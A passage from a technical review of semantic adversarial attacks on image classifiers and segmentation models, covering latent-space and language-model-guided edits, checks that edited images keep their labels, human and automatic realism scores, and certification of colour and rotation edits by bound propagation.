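| HopSkipJump on pixels | 0.538 | 0.569 | 0.728 | 0.821 | 0.895 |
| Latent-HSJA | 0.665 | 0.719 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.819 |

Latent-HSJA, which searches the latent space, does better than the pixel attack when queries are scarce, because its early steps change the whole face coherently instead of leaving a noisy blend. By 10,000 queries, the pixel attack does better. The comparison favours Latent-HSJA because its score measures similarity to StyleGAN2's reconstruction of the source photograph rather than to the photograph itself.

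With Clarifai's permission, the researchers also attacked its celebrity recogniser, which can identify over 10,000 people. Five attacks, each using about 20,000 queries and costing about \$20, reached an average similarity of only 0.694. The resulting faces lie on a path between two real people, so some may have kept enough of the target's features to be a reasonable match. Na and colleagues note that even a code close to the source's sometimes gave an unsuitable picture.

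Staying on the boundary also means that rounding can undo the attack. When Chen and colleagues adapted Latent-HSJA to their diffusion model, many of its pictures returned to the correct class once saved as ordinary 8-bit files, which round every pixel value. The classifier's accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries and rose to 45.2% after 7,200, because the extra queries moved the pictures closer to the originals but kept them on the boundary. Their score-based attack lowered accuracy to 20.8% with 360 queries, but it had more information than a label-only attack, which could avoid much of the rounding problem by stopping slightly inside the wrong class.

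### Latent chords

In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) try to fix two weaknesses of Latent-HSJA. Its generator reproduces the original photograph imperfectly, and it can produce only a low-dimensional set of images, which may not include an adversarial image close to the original.

Their attack uses only the difference between two generated pictures, which they call a chord, and adds it to the real photograph:

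$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \mathrm{Gen}(z) - \mathrm{Gen}(z_0)\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the code of the photograph x. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.60, the generator reproduces it as 0.55, and the edit raises the generated value to 0.65. The attack adds the difference of 0.10 to the real pixel and gets 0.70. With no edit, it returns the photograph exactly. This removes the reconstruction error described earlier, at least for small edits.

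The claim about dimensions is less convincing. Khine and colleagues prove that if the latent code has k entries, the set of all differences between two generated pictures has at most 2k dimensions, and they conclude that the attack can search a space up to twice as large. But the attack holds $z_0$ fixed for each photograph, so one of the two pictures never changes. The available differences therefore have at most k dimensions, the same limit as for the generated pictures themselves. The attack's advantage must come from something else, probably from starting at the exact photograph.

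The search also follows a semicircle, which is a better path than a straight line. The semicircle runs from $z_0$ to a known boundary point at distance D and bends towards the estimated direction of the wrong class. A point on it at an angle ψ from the straight line between its ends is at distance D cos ψ from $z_0$, so a crossing at 60 degrees halves the size of the change. No point on the path is farther than D from $z_0$, and the search can repeatedly halve the angle to find where the label changes.

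With 5,000 queries against a 50-layer network on ImageNet photographs, the method produced pictures with a structural similarity to the original (where 1 means identical) of 0.906 when the attacker had to reach a chosen wrong class, and 0.996 when any wrong class would do. The best pixel attacks in the comparison reached 0.581 and 0.860. For a chosen class, the search has to start from a code that already produces that class, and the method sometimes uses gradient steps to find one. An attacker who sees only labels can't take those steps through the target model and would need a substitute model.

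At a similarity of 0.996, the edit is barely visible. Latent chords are therefore better suited to inconspicuous changes than to attribute edits such as adding glasses or changing the weather, which should be visible.

### Searching over words

A grid search covers only the attributes someone chose for it, and a latent space may have no direction for the change that matters. Written instructions such as "make it dusk" or "put the dog in a kitchen" cover many more changes. But an attacker can't follow a gradient from "dusk" to "snow", and there are too many possible sentences to try them all. A language model narrows the search by generating edits that are likely to make sense.

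*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes the full loop. A language model that can also read images proposes an instruction p, an image editor carries it out, and the target model scores the result. The attack tries to maximise

$$J(p) = \max_{c \ne y} s_c(G(x,p)) - s_y(G(x,p)),$$

which is the margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the target model is wrong. The algorithm keeps a record of which proposals did better and which did worse, and the language model uses it to write the next ones until the query budget runs out.

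Related methods change a text description instead of editing a photograph. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) optimises the words of a prompt for a text-to-image model so that the generated picture fools a classifier. The prompts also worked with other image generators, including Midjourney and DALL·E 3, and against other classifiers. This suggests that the misclassifications came at least partly from what the words described, since a different generator wouldn't reproduce the same faint noise. *UNBOX* (2026) revises a description to raise a classifier's score for a chosen class. One language-model agent suggests changes based on the score, and another rewrites the text. The aim is to learn what the classifier associates with the class, rather than to fool it on a particular image.

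*LANCE*, an earlier method by Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), chooses its edits without using the target model's errors as feedback. A captioning model describes a photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture, such as photo or sketch. A filter removes changes that are too close in meaning to the correct label. Prompt-to-Prompt then edits the photograph to fit the new caption, and CLIP checks that the picture changed in the same way as the text.

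Prabhu and colleagues applied LANCE to 15 ImageNet classes that models often recognise by their surroundings. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Originals | Rebuilt without an edit | Random word changes | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

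Reconstruction error explains almost none of the drop, but wrong labels may explain much of it. Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95%. If the other 5% count as errors, they could account for about 4 points of the 5.8-point drop in ResNet-50's accuracy. Such failures are hard to dismiss when the drop is so small, though Prabhu and colleagues consider them too rare to matter much.

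CLIP, the only model in the table that matches pictures with text, lost 14% of its original accuracy, while the others lost 5% to 8%. But CLIP also helped select the edited pictures, which may have favoured edits it responds to strongly.

### From one picture to a whole dataset

An attack on one photograph needs one harmful edit, which may be useless on the next photograph. A developer usually wants to know whether an attribute causes errors in general. To find out, the developer applies the same kind of edit to n photographs and measures

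$$\mathrm{Acc}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(G(x_i,a)) = y_i\big],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A small average drop in accuracy is no evidence that a model is safe against an attacker, who can choose the most damaging change for each image. Suppose a model recognises 100 photographs of cars, and each of five paint colours fools it on a different 20 of them. Each colour alone lowers accuracy only to 80%, but an attacker who chooses the colour separately for each photograph lowers it to zero.

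Individual failures can still point to a general weakness. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes and looked for groups that greatly altered ResNet-50's confidence. The model's recognition of howler monkeys depended on the background colour, and that of dog sleds on the breed of dog. A tester who tries many attributes should confirm the worst ones on new photographs, because a few harmless attributes will seem harmful by chance.

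The Gen4Seg tests of 13 segmentation models are dataset-wide in this sense. Yin and colleagues changed colour, material, weather and style on Pascal VOC, and repeated the test on COCO-Stuff, a harder collection with 172 categories. The table gives the average drop in overlap score, in points out of 100, from unedited reconstructions, which scored only 43.89 on COCO-Stuff.

| Edited attribute | Drop on Pascal VOC | Drop on COCO-Stuff |
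|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 2.72 | 1.97 |
| Weather | 3.55 | 6.42 |
| Style, such as painting or sketch | 7.04 | 8.30 |
| Object material | 23.15 | 4.74 |

On Pascal VOC, changes of material did the most damage to all the models, but on COCO-Stuff, changes of style did more damage than changes of material to all 13. The COCO-Stuff results therefore contradict Yin and colleagues' conclusion that all the models are most vulnerable to changes of material. One likely reason for the difference is that COCO-Stuff also scores background regions such as grass and sky, which change when the style changes but not when one object gets a new material. Shrinking or moving objects lowered the average score by at most 3.5 points on either dataset.

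Five of the 13 models are multimodal, meaning they accept category names as text. They kept 90% to 94% of their score under appearance edits on Pascal VOC, compared with 81% to 86% for the older convolutional networks. Under material edits alone, the multimodal CATSeg fell from 93.7 to 77.9, while PSPNet, a convolutional network from 2017, fell from 76.1 to 45.1. This advantage disappeared when objects shrank or moved. The multimodal models also have stronger components and much more training data, so the text input may not explain their greater robustness.

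Common ways of altering training pictures did not help Mask2Former with changes in appearance. Yin and colleagues trained the model with four of them, which blank out patches, paste in patches from other photographs, or vary colours and add noise. All four raised its score on unedited reconstructions from 87.5 to between 89.6 and 91.6, but lowered its score on pictures with changed materials from 61.5 to between 48.5 and 56.8. Pasting in patches did help when objects moved, raising the score for the larger of two shifts from 72.0 to 74.5.

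## Does the edited image keep its label?

Attribute edits can change an image's correct label, whereas an attacker limited to small pixel changes can assume it stays the same. Limiting the distance between the original and edited images doesn't solve this, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its meaning. Dark glasses may change 5% of the pixel values in a portrait without changing who it shows, while filling in ten of the 784 pixels of a handwritten 3, about 1%, can turn it into an 8.

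A reported attack success can be spurious in three ways. First, the edit may have changed the correct label. If an attacker reshapes a face until it looks like someone else, a recognition system that no longer finds a match is correct. Second, the edited picture may be so unnaturally smeared or distorted that the classifier would have failed on it regardless of the attribute. Third, the search may have added ordinary adversarial noise along with the edit, so that people see blond hair but the noise causes the error.

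Whether the hair colour or the noise caused the error should matter to a developer, even if it may not matter to an attacker. A developer who wrongly blames hair colour will collect more photographs of blond people and leave the model vulnerable to the noise.

### Counting the attacker's parameters

Counting the numbers that an attacker can adjust gives a rough measure of the risk of hidden noise. For a picture with n = 196,608 pixel values, the most damaging small change of a fixed $\ell_2$ size follows the classifier's gradient. If the attacker can move the picture in only k directions, and these are unrelated to the gradient, the best available change is typically √(k/n) times as effective.

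| What the attacker adjusts | Numbers (k) | Effectiveness as noise |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute setting | 1 | 0.2% |
| Six attribute settings | 6 | 0.6% |
| Fine part of a StyleGAN code | 5,120 | 16% |
| SemanticAdv's feature tensor, for street scenes | 262,144 | up to 100% |
| All the weights of a large generator | millions | up to 100% |

An attacker who can adjust only a single attribute setting has almost no room to add noise. If the edit fools the classifier, either the visible change is large or the classifier is unusually sensitive to that attribute, so the attribute explains the failure in both cases. An attacker with more parameters than the image has pixel values could in principle add any faint pattern. Qiu and colleagues present the flexibility of their tensor as an advantage over adjusting the attribute itself. The objection is that the attack is stronger because it is no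 longer an attribute edit, so its success rates for "glasses" or "pale skin" can't show how robust a model is to glasses or pale skin.

One could reply that the count gives only an upper limit on how much noise an attack could hide and doesn't show that it hid any. A generator may be unable to produce most faint patterns, and SemanticAdv's smoothness penalty discourages speckle. This is fair, but it shifts the burden of proof to whoever claims that the attribute caused the error.

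A low count can also be misleading. SemDiff's final search adjusts few numbers, but those numbers control networks that were already trained partly to fool the target model. The count should include everything fitted to the target, including all the weights of those networks.

Working in a latent space doesn't necessarily give an attacker control over a feature that people can see, which is what matters. *Latent Magic* (2023) points out that networks built to generate pixel noise usually compress the picture and expand it again, so they are latent-space attacks too. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020) gives the example of a handwritten 7. Random noise in the latent code may cause an error, but the attacker can't control what the digit will look like. Changing one latent factor that affects one feature gives the attacker that control.

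### Controls

Five checks help to separate a real attribute failure from a spurious one.

1. Rebuild the picture with no edit, to catch errors that come from reconstruction alone.
2. Make the same edit without fitting anything to the target. SemanticAdv does badly on this check, since plain StarGAN edits almost never fooled the face matcher.
3. Try random settings from the same range. Random draws contain no information about the classifier's gradient, so if they fool the model often, hidden noise isn't the reason, though bad pictures or changed labels still could be. If only a search succeeds, the number of parameters matters. A rare combination of three attributes is plausible, but a rare combination of 200,000 tensor entries looks much more like noise.
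4. Test the pictures on other models. An error that many models share is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.
5. Ask people for the label without showing them the original, which would give the answer away. Real pictures mixed in with the edited ones show how often people disagree with the official label anyway.

Testing whether an edited image also fools other classifiers is the weakest of these checks, because noise can transfer between classifiers too. Song and colleagues made digits that fooled a pixel-trained classifier, kept those whose labels people had confirmed, and gave them to five other classifiers. Accuracy stayed between 77.1% and 95.1%, so most of the digits fooled only the classifier they were made for. When the attack also added noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, the digits transferred better, and accuracy fell to between 63.0% and 84.9%. Making the same edit with a different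 editor is a stronger test, because the second editor wouldn't reproduce the first one's noise.

The last check has to work differently for face recognition, because viewers can't name people they don't know. Instead, the viewer has to compare the edited face with another photograph of the original person and say whether both show the same person.

People also have to check the edited photographs that fooled the model, rather than a random sample of all the edited ones. Suppose an attack edits 1,000 photographs and changes the correct label of 50. If the model's answer changes on 100 photographs, including those 50, then half of the reported successes are spurious, even though only 5% of the edited photographs changed label.

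### Song and colleagues' crowd workers

Song and colleagues' generated digits had no original image to take a label from, so people had to label them. For each of the ten digits, they generated 1,000 pictures that a certified classifier got wrong. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each picture, choosing "N/A" if it looked like no digit, and the majority vote became the label. On real digits, this procedure gave the official label 99.6% of the time.

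On average, 88.8% of the generated digits kept their intended label, but the rate was 96.3% for the digit 8 and only 57.3% for the digit 1. Against another certified classifier, the rate for the digit 1 was 48.3%, so more than half of the supposed 1s that "fooled" that classifier didn't look like 1s to people either. Part of the attack's loss rewarded images that a second classifier recognised as the intended digit, but for the digit 1 this was evidently a poor substitute for human judgement.

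A majority of five is also a lenient standard. If each worker has a 60% chance of seeing the intended digit, a majority will see it 68% of the time, but all five will see it only 8% of the time.

In a separate test, workers who saw a generated digit next to a real one correctly picked the generated one 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Song and colleagues instead raised the pixel budget of projected gradient descent until it succeeded about as often, workers spotted the altered digits 92.9% of the time. So people could usually tell that the generated digits weren't real, even though they read most of them as intended. A study therefore has to test separately whether images keep their label and whether they look natural.

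### Adversarial Pivotal Tuning

Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, gave the attacker the largest number of parameters in the table above. Their attack first finds the latent code with which StyleGAN-XL, a generator trained on ImageNet, best reproduces a photograph. It then freezes the code and adjusts the generator's weights to minimise

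$$L_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{fool}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{real}}.$$

$L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ keeps the picture close to the photograph, $L_{\mathrm{fool}}$ pushes the classifier towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and $L_{\mathrm{real}}$ penalises pictures that StyleGAN-XL's discriminators can distinguish from real ones. The search stops when a combined pixel and perceptual distance reaches 0.2. Nobody chooses which attribute to change, and in the sample pictures the attack removed a mantis's eye and the lettering on an airship.

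Christensen and colleagues ran a user study with 25 people and 40 photographs. Separate groups saw the different kinds of picture and labeled each picture.

| Pictures | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 95.0 |
| Adversarial Pivotal Tuning | 90.0 |
| The same method with a diffusion model | 85.0 |
| Pixel noise added to StyleGAN-XL reconstructions | 42.5 |
| Search over StyleGAN-XL's latent code | 12.5 |

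The results for real photographs and the new attack differ by two pictures. Pixel noise rarely makes an object unrecognisable, so the 42.5% probably reflects poor reconstructions more than the noise. The 12.5% is for a search limited to the latent code. Such a search has fewer parameters and less room to add noise, but here it had to change the picture so much that people no longer recognised the object. Adjusting the weights kept the label, but the attack might then be adding noise.

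When people saw the original image and its class first, a majority agreed in 95% of cases that the edit had preserved the class. But only 13 of the 40 pictures (32.5%) both kept their class and fooled the classifier. Thirteen pictures are a small sample for judging the attack's successes.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack lowered the target classifier's accuracy from 77.1% to 57.7%. Changed labels could account for perhaps 5 of those 19 points, and general damage to the pictures might account for more. Nine other classifiers lost between 10 and 22 points on the same pictures, and when Christensen and colleagues attacked a second target, four of the seven others lost more accuracy than the target did. Some of the effect was specific to the first target, though, since its average confidence in the correct class fell by 46 points and the others' by only 10 to 20.

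Running the method without $L_{\mathrm{fool}}$ would show how often the editor alone fools the classifier. Christensen and colleagues report this for only seven pictures, and they do so inconsistently. They write in the main text that one of the seven fools the classifier, but in a caption that all but one do. The caption is probably wrong, because another passage describes these pictures as unable to fool the classifier.

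The attack may also add hidden noise, since one of the published examples fools a classifier with no clear visible change. Training the classifier on ordinary pixel noise lowered its accuracy under the attack from 57.7% to 51.2%. This is only weak evidence that the attack isn't just noise, because the same training hardly helped against pixel noise either, raising accuracy from 2.4% to 3.0%.

### Human ratings of diffusion attacks

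Fazlija and colleagues ran the largest human evaluation of attacks like these. Each of 346 people rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images from one of six attacks, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The raters had to pass tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. The attacks targeted an ImageNet classifier trained on pixels.

| Attack | Method | Success rate (%) | Rating, adversarial | Rating, real |
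|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | shifts hue and saturation | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | recolours with a trained network | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | recolours each region separately | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues concluded that pictures look alike only if there was evidence that their average ratings differed by less than 0.2, not merely if there was no significant difference. Every attack's gap was far above 0.2, and even AdvPP's was 1.1.

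DiffAttack did better in a smaller study in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), where eight people looked at pictures one at a time and said whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean pictures original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's and between 11.5% and 19.2% of those from three other attacks. The small number of viewers may explain the difference from Fazlija and colleagues' result. The target may also explain it, since a pixel-trained classifier probably forces an attack to make bigger changes.

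In both studies, viewers judged whether a picture looked modified, but not what it showed. This matters because a picture can look real precisely because the attack has replaced the object that gave it its label. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, and Chen and colleagues also found that ACA replaces large parts of the content. Yet viewers found its pictures more convincing than DiffAttack's, which keep the layout.

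Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, try to stop strong attacks from distorting the main object by adding a less prominent object, the carrier, to the background. Each attack step has a fixed total size, shared among the regions of the picture according to the gradient. If the gradient has length 3 on the main object and 4 elsewhere, the main object's share of the step has length 3/5 of the total. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length 12 reduces this to 3/13. They report that viewers in a blinded human study still saw the original object as the main content.

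In one version, however, the carrier belongs to the attacker's target class. If a teapot is behind the dog and the classifier outputs "teapot", that label matches an object in the image. Fazlija and colleagues excluded photographs containing two ImageNet objects for this reason.

### What FID and LPIPS measure

Many papers replace human judges with automatic scores. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two groups of pictures. A fixed network turns every picture into a list of features, and the score treats each group's features as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ:

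$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The FID formula does not use labels. If an editor paired each cat image in a collection with a dog image and turned each into the other, the collection would contain the same images as before, so the FID would be zero even though every edit had changed the label.

A low FID doesn't mean that individual pictures look real either. Christensen and colleagues' edited pictures had an FID of 23.72 from a sample of training photographs, while real test photographs had 25.99 from the same sample. The edited pictures thus scored better than real ones, but people rated their realism at only 3.55 out of 5 on average. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, a metric closely related to FID ranked NCF best of the six attacks and AdvPP worst, the reverse of how people judged them.

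LPIPS compares one edited picture with its original. It passes both through a network and adds up the weighted differences between their features φ over the network's layers l and the positions p in each layer:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_p \big\|w_l\odot(\phi_{l,p}(x)-\phi_{l,p}(x'))\big\|_2^2.$$

$N_l$ is the number of positions, and the weights $w_l$ are learned from people's judgements of which pictures look more alike. The LPIPS distance between two images doesn't determine whether they have the same label. Repainting a car can give a high distance even though it is still a car, and adding a few strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 can give a low one.

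Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 scores of this kind, including LPIPS, with their raters' judgements of individual pictures. The most consistent score, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement) for Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts, but only 0.27, 0.10 and 0.14 for the three diffusion attacks.

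## Certifying edits that have a formula by bounding the network

Attributes such as hue and brightness vary continuously, so an attack can't test every setting. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of a classifier that gets a picture right when it is rotated by 30° and by 30.00009°, but could still get it wrong at some angle in between. To rule that out, a verifier has to check every setting in the range at once.

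A few edits can be certified by testing every possible result. Mohapatra and colleagues checked every shift of a small picture by whole pixels, and every position and size of a square patch covering part of it, in under two seconds on average. Brightness changes can also be tested exhaustively if the classifier only receives 8-bit pictures. After rounding, a brightness range from −0.2 to 0.2 contains only 103 different pictures, one for each step of 1/255. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical for other edits, because a hue shift changes different pixels at different settings, and adding another attribute multiplies the number of pictures.

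### Bounding the margin

Bound propagation takes a range of inputs and computes limits on the output of each layer in turn. Weighted sums are easy to limit. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, the unit that replaces negative values with zero. If its input z is always positive or always negative over the range, the ReLU acts as a straight line and the verifier loses nothing. If z can go from a negative value l to a positive value u, the verifier encloses the bent function between two straight lines:

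$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

For z between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which is 0.75 too high at z = 0. A weighted sum of linear functions is also linear, so the verifier can work back from the last layer to the first and obtain a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of that function over the range is easy to compute, and a positive minimum proves that the classifier is robust.

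Suppose a network's margin depends on a brightness setting b between −0.2 and 0.2 as follows:

$$\text{margin}(b) = 0.05 + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - 0.5\,b.$$

The true minimum is 0.05, at b = 0. If the verifier bounds the last two terms separately, the ReLU is at least 0 and the other term is at least −0.1, so the lower bound is −0.05, which proves nothing. If it uses the lower line with α = 0.5, the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.05. Other slopes give looser bounds, and both α = 0 and α = 1 give −0.05. Splitting the range at b = 0 also gives 0.05 with any slope, because the ReLU is linear on each half.

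The errors compound in a deep network because loose limits on one layer widen the ranges in the next, so more of its ReLUs have inputs that can be either positive or negative.

### Why a box of pixels is too loose

Most verifiers were built for pixel noise and take a box as input, meaning a separate interval for each pixel value. The simplest way to certify an edit is therefore to compute the range of values it can give each pixel and pass the resulting box to the verifier. The resulting proof is valid because the box contains every edited picture, but the box also contains many pictures that the edit can't produce.

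Suppose a picture has two pixels, (0.6, 0.2), and the classifier's margin is $x_1 - x_2 - 0.1$. Changing the brightness by b shifts both pixels equally, so the margin stays at 0.3 for every b. If b is limited to 0.2 either way, the box lets the first pixel range from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second, independently, from 0 to 0.4. The box includes (0.4, 0.4), which no brightness change can produce because it would have to darken one pixel and brighten the other. The margin there is −0.1, so the verifier can't certify the box, even though the classifier is robust to brightness changes.

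### Semantify-NN

Mohapatra and colleagues avoid the box by making the edit part of the network. Their method, Semantify-NN, adds layers in front of the classifier to compute the edited picture from the attribute settings. The combined network takes only these settings as inputs, so an ordinary verifier can bound the margin over a range of one or two numbers instead of thousands of pixels. In the two-pixel example, the verifier works with (0.6 + b) − (0.2 + b) − 0.1, where b cancels, and finds the correct margin of 0.3.

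The extra layers are specific to one photograph, whose pixel values become fixed weights in them. For brightness and contrast, a pixel of 0.6 becomes

$$\mathrm{clip}(0.6 + 0.6\,a_c + a_b), \qquad \mathrm{clip}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1).$$

This is linear in the two settings except for the clipping, which takes two ReLUs.

Colour edits look harder, because computing a pixel's hue or saturation from its red, green and blue values involves maxima and divisions. But these steps depend only on the original photograph, so Semantify-NN can do them in advance. The part that depends on the setting consists of straight segments, which ReLUs reproduce exactly. For a pixel with smallest value m, gap d and shifted hue h′ between 0 and 6, the new red value is

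$$r' = m + d\,\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h'-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h'-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h'-4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h'-5)\big).$$

Saturation needs only the clipping function. A lightness edit moves a pixel's lightness l to l + a, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and reduces the differences between its colours as it approaches either end:

$$r' = \mathrm{clip}(l+a) + \frac{r-l}{T(l)}\,T(l+a), \qquad T(v) = 1 - |2\,\mathrm{clip}(v) - 1|.$$

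Raising the lightness of the dull orange pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) from 0.5 to 0.75 gives the paler pixel (0.9, 0.7, 0.6). The function T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 in straight lines, so three ReLUs are enough to compute it.

Mohapatra and colleagues tested the method on small classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table's first three columns of figures give the largest change of setting certified, on average, using a box with a separate interval for each pixel, using the extra layers, and using the extra layers with a split range. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search found an error. Hue is measured on a scale where a full turn is 6.

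| Edit and network | Box | Layers | Layers and splitting | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue, CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Hue, GTSRB, fully connected | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation, CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Saturation, CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
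| Saturation, GTSRB, fully connected | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness, CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Lightness, CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Lightness, GTSRB, fully connected | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The box certifies almost nothing. With the extra layers and splitting, the certified range reaches at least 90% of the distance to the nearest known error in every row but the first. This leaves little uncertainty about where single-attribute colour edits start to cause errors in these networks. Adding edited pictures to the training data widened the ranges only slightly, for example from 2.310 to 2.407 for hue on traffic signs.

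The ranges may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Each test seems to have considered only one randomly chosen wrong class, and checking every wrong class could only narrow the range or leave it unchanged. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were also only 60% to 70% accurate on unaltered pictures. A hue shift of 2.3 is more than a third of the way around the colour wheel, enough to turn a red-rimmed traffic sign blue or green. Colour is part of a traffic sign's meaning, so the original label may no longer be correct.

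### Splitting the range

A verifier can certify a wide range by splitting it into parts and certifying each one separately. This tightens the bounds because each ReLU's input varies less within a part, but the running time grows with the number of parts.

Mohapatra and colleagues proved that some ranges have to be split. If a linear-bound verifier certifies a set of pictures in one pass, using the same lines for all of them, it also certifies every weighted average of those pictures. They show two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. A good classifier should label that average "8", so no single pass can certify the label "3" for both copies. The problem is milder for hue. Shifting the hue by a third of a turn cycles a pixel's red, green and blue values, so averaging a picture with copies shifted by one third and two thirds of a turn gives an entirely grey picture.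 A single pass over the whole colour wheel would therefore have to prove that the classifier recognises the object in grey as well.

Splitting the range into a few parts is enough for colour edits. Rotation is much less linear, because each pixel of the rotated picture depends on a different few pixels of the original as the angle changes. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that ordinary splitting would take about 40,000 parts for rotation. They use implicit splitting, which computes each neuron's limits separately for many small parts, merges them, and draws one set of lines for all the parts. A single pass with merged limits takes much less computation than a full pass for every part, but the result about averages still applies to it, so they also cut the range into half-degree intervals and used 100 implicit parts in each.

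On handwritten digits, one fully connected network had an average certified rotation of 0.6° without splitting and 46.2° with both kinds of splitting, compared with 51.4° for the nearest error a grid search found. The gap was much wider for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with a certified rotation of 10.7° and the nearest error at 30.8°.

DeepG, an earlier method for rotations and similar edits, bounds the picture itself instead of adding layers. For each pixel, it samples angles and fits lower and upper bounds that are linear in the angle, then refines them by optimisation so that they enclose the pixel's value across the whole interval of angles. It then passes these bounds to an existing verifier. Because the bounds depend on the angle, they preserve some of the connection between pixels that a box loses. DeepG also splits the interval into equal parts.

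### VeeP and the choice of splits

Splitting the range into equal parts is crude, because some proofs fail if the parts are too wide, and the verifier wastes time on proofs it could have combined if they are too narrow. Another common strategy is to try the whole range first and halve any part where the proof fails, which is a simple form of branch and bound. This adapts the split to the network but spends a lot of time on parts that are far too wide.

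Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, use earlier proof attempts to predict how wide the next part should be. Their system, VeeP, uses layers like those of Semantify-NN and starts at the unedited picture. At each step it picks a width δ and asks a verifier to prove the next stretch of the range. It chooses the width using two patterns that they observed in several verifiers:

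$$\text{speed}(\delta) \approx p\,\delta\,e^{-q\delta}, \qquad \text{margin bound}(\delta) \approx r + s\,e^{t\delta}.$$

Speed is the width proved per minute. A wider part covers more ground, but with a large network the running time grows roughly exponentially with the width, so the speed peaks at δ = 1/q. If q is 100, the best width is 0.01, and doubling it would cover twice as much but take 2.7 times as long. The other formula describes how the lower bound on the margin falls as the part gets wider and the straight-line errors grow. VeeP picks the width that gives the highest speed while keeping the predicted bound positive.

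VeeP estimates the constants p to t from its last few attempts. It also runs the classifier once at the current setting, which gives the exact margin for a width of zero. On one ImageNet photograph with a target brightness range of 0.2, it began with trial widths of 0.0001 and 0.001, then predicted 0.0028 for the next part.

A bad prediction wastes time but can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier still has to prove every part. If an attempt fails, VeeP tries a narrower part, and if even a width of 0.00001 fails, it stops, on the assumption that an error is close by. It doesn't have to find that error, so it isn't a complete verifier in the usual sense. With two attributes, VeeP covers the range with small squares instead of intervals.

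For large pictures, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also had to save memory by storing only the layers' nonzero weights. A fully connected colour layer for a 224 by 224 photograph would take over 60 gigabytes to store in full, but nearly all its weights are zero because each edited pixel depends only on the same pixel in the original.

The table compares VeeP with repeated halving. Each percentage shows how much of the distance to the nearest error found by a grid search was certified, averaged over 50 photographs for the two "Tiny" networks and ten for the others.

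| Network and dataset | Edit | Nearest known error | VeeP | Repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny, CIFAR-10 | hue | 3.36 | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min |
| ResNetTiny, CIFAR-10 | brightness and contrast | 0.30 each | 96% in 73 min | 49% in 145 min |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | brightness | 0.41 | 100% in 88 min | 58% in 150 min |
| AlexNetTiny, ImageNet | hue | 0.99 | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min |
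| AlexNet, ImageNet | brightness | 0.42 | 92% in 130 min | 6% in 180 min |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | saturation | 0.56 | 100% in 67 min | 52% in 165 min |
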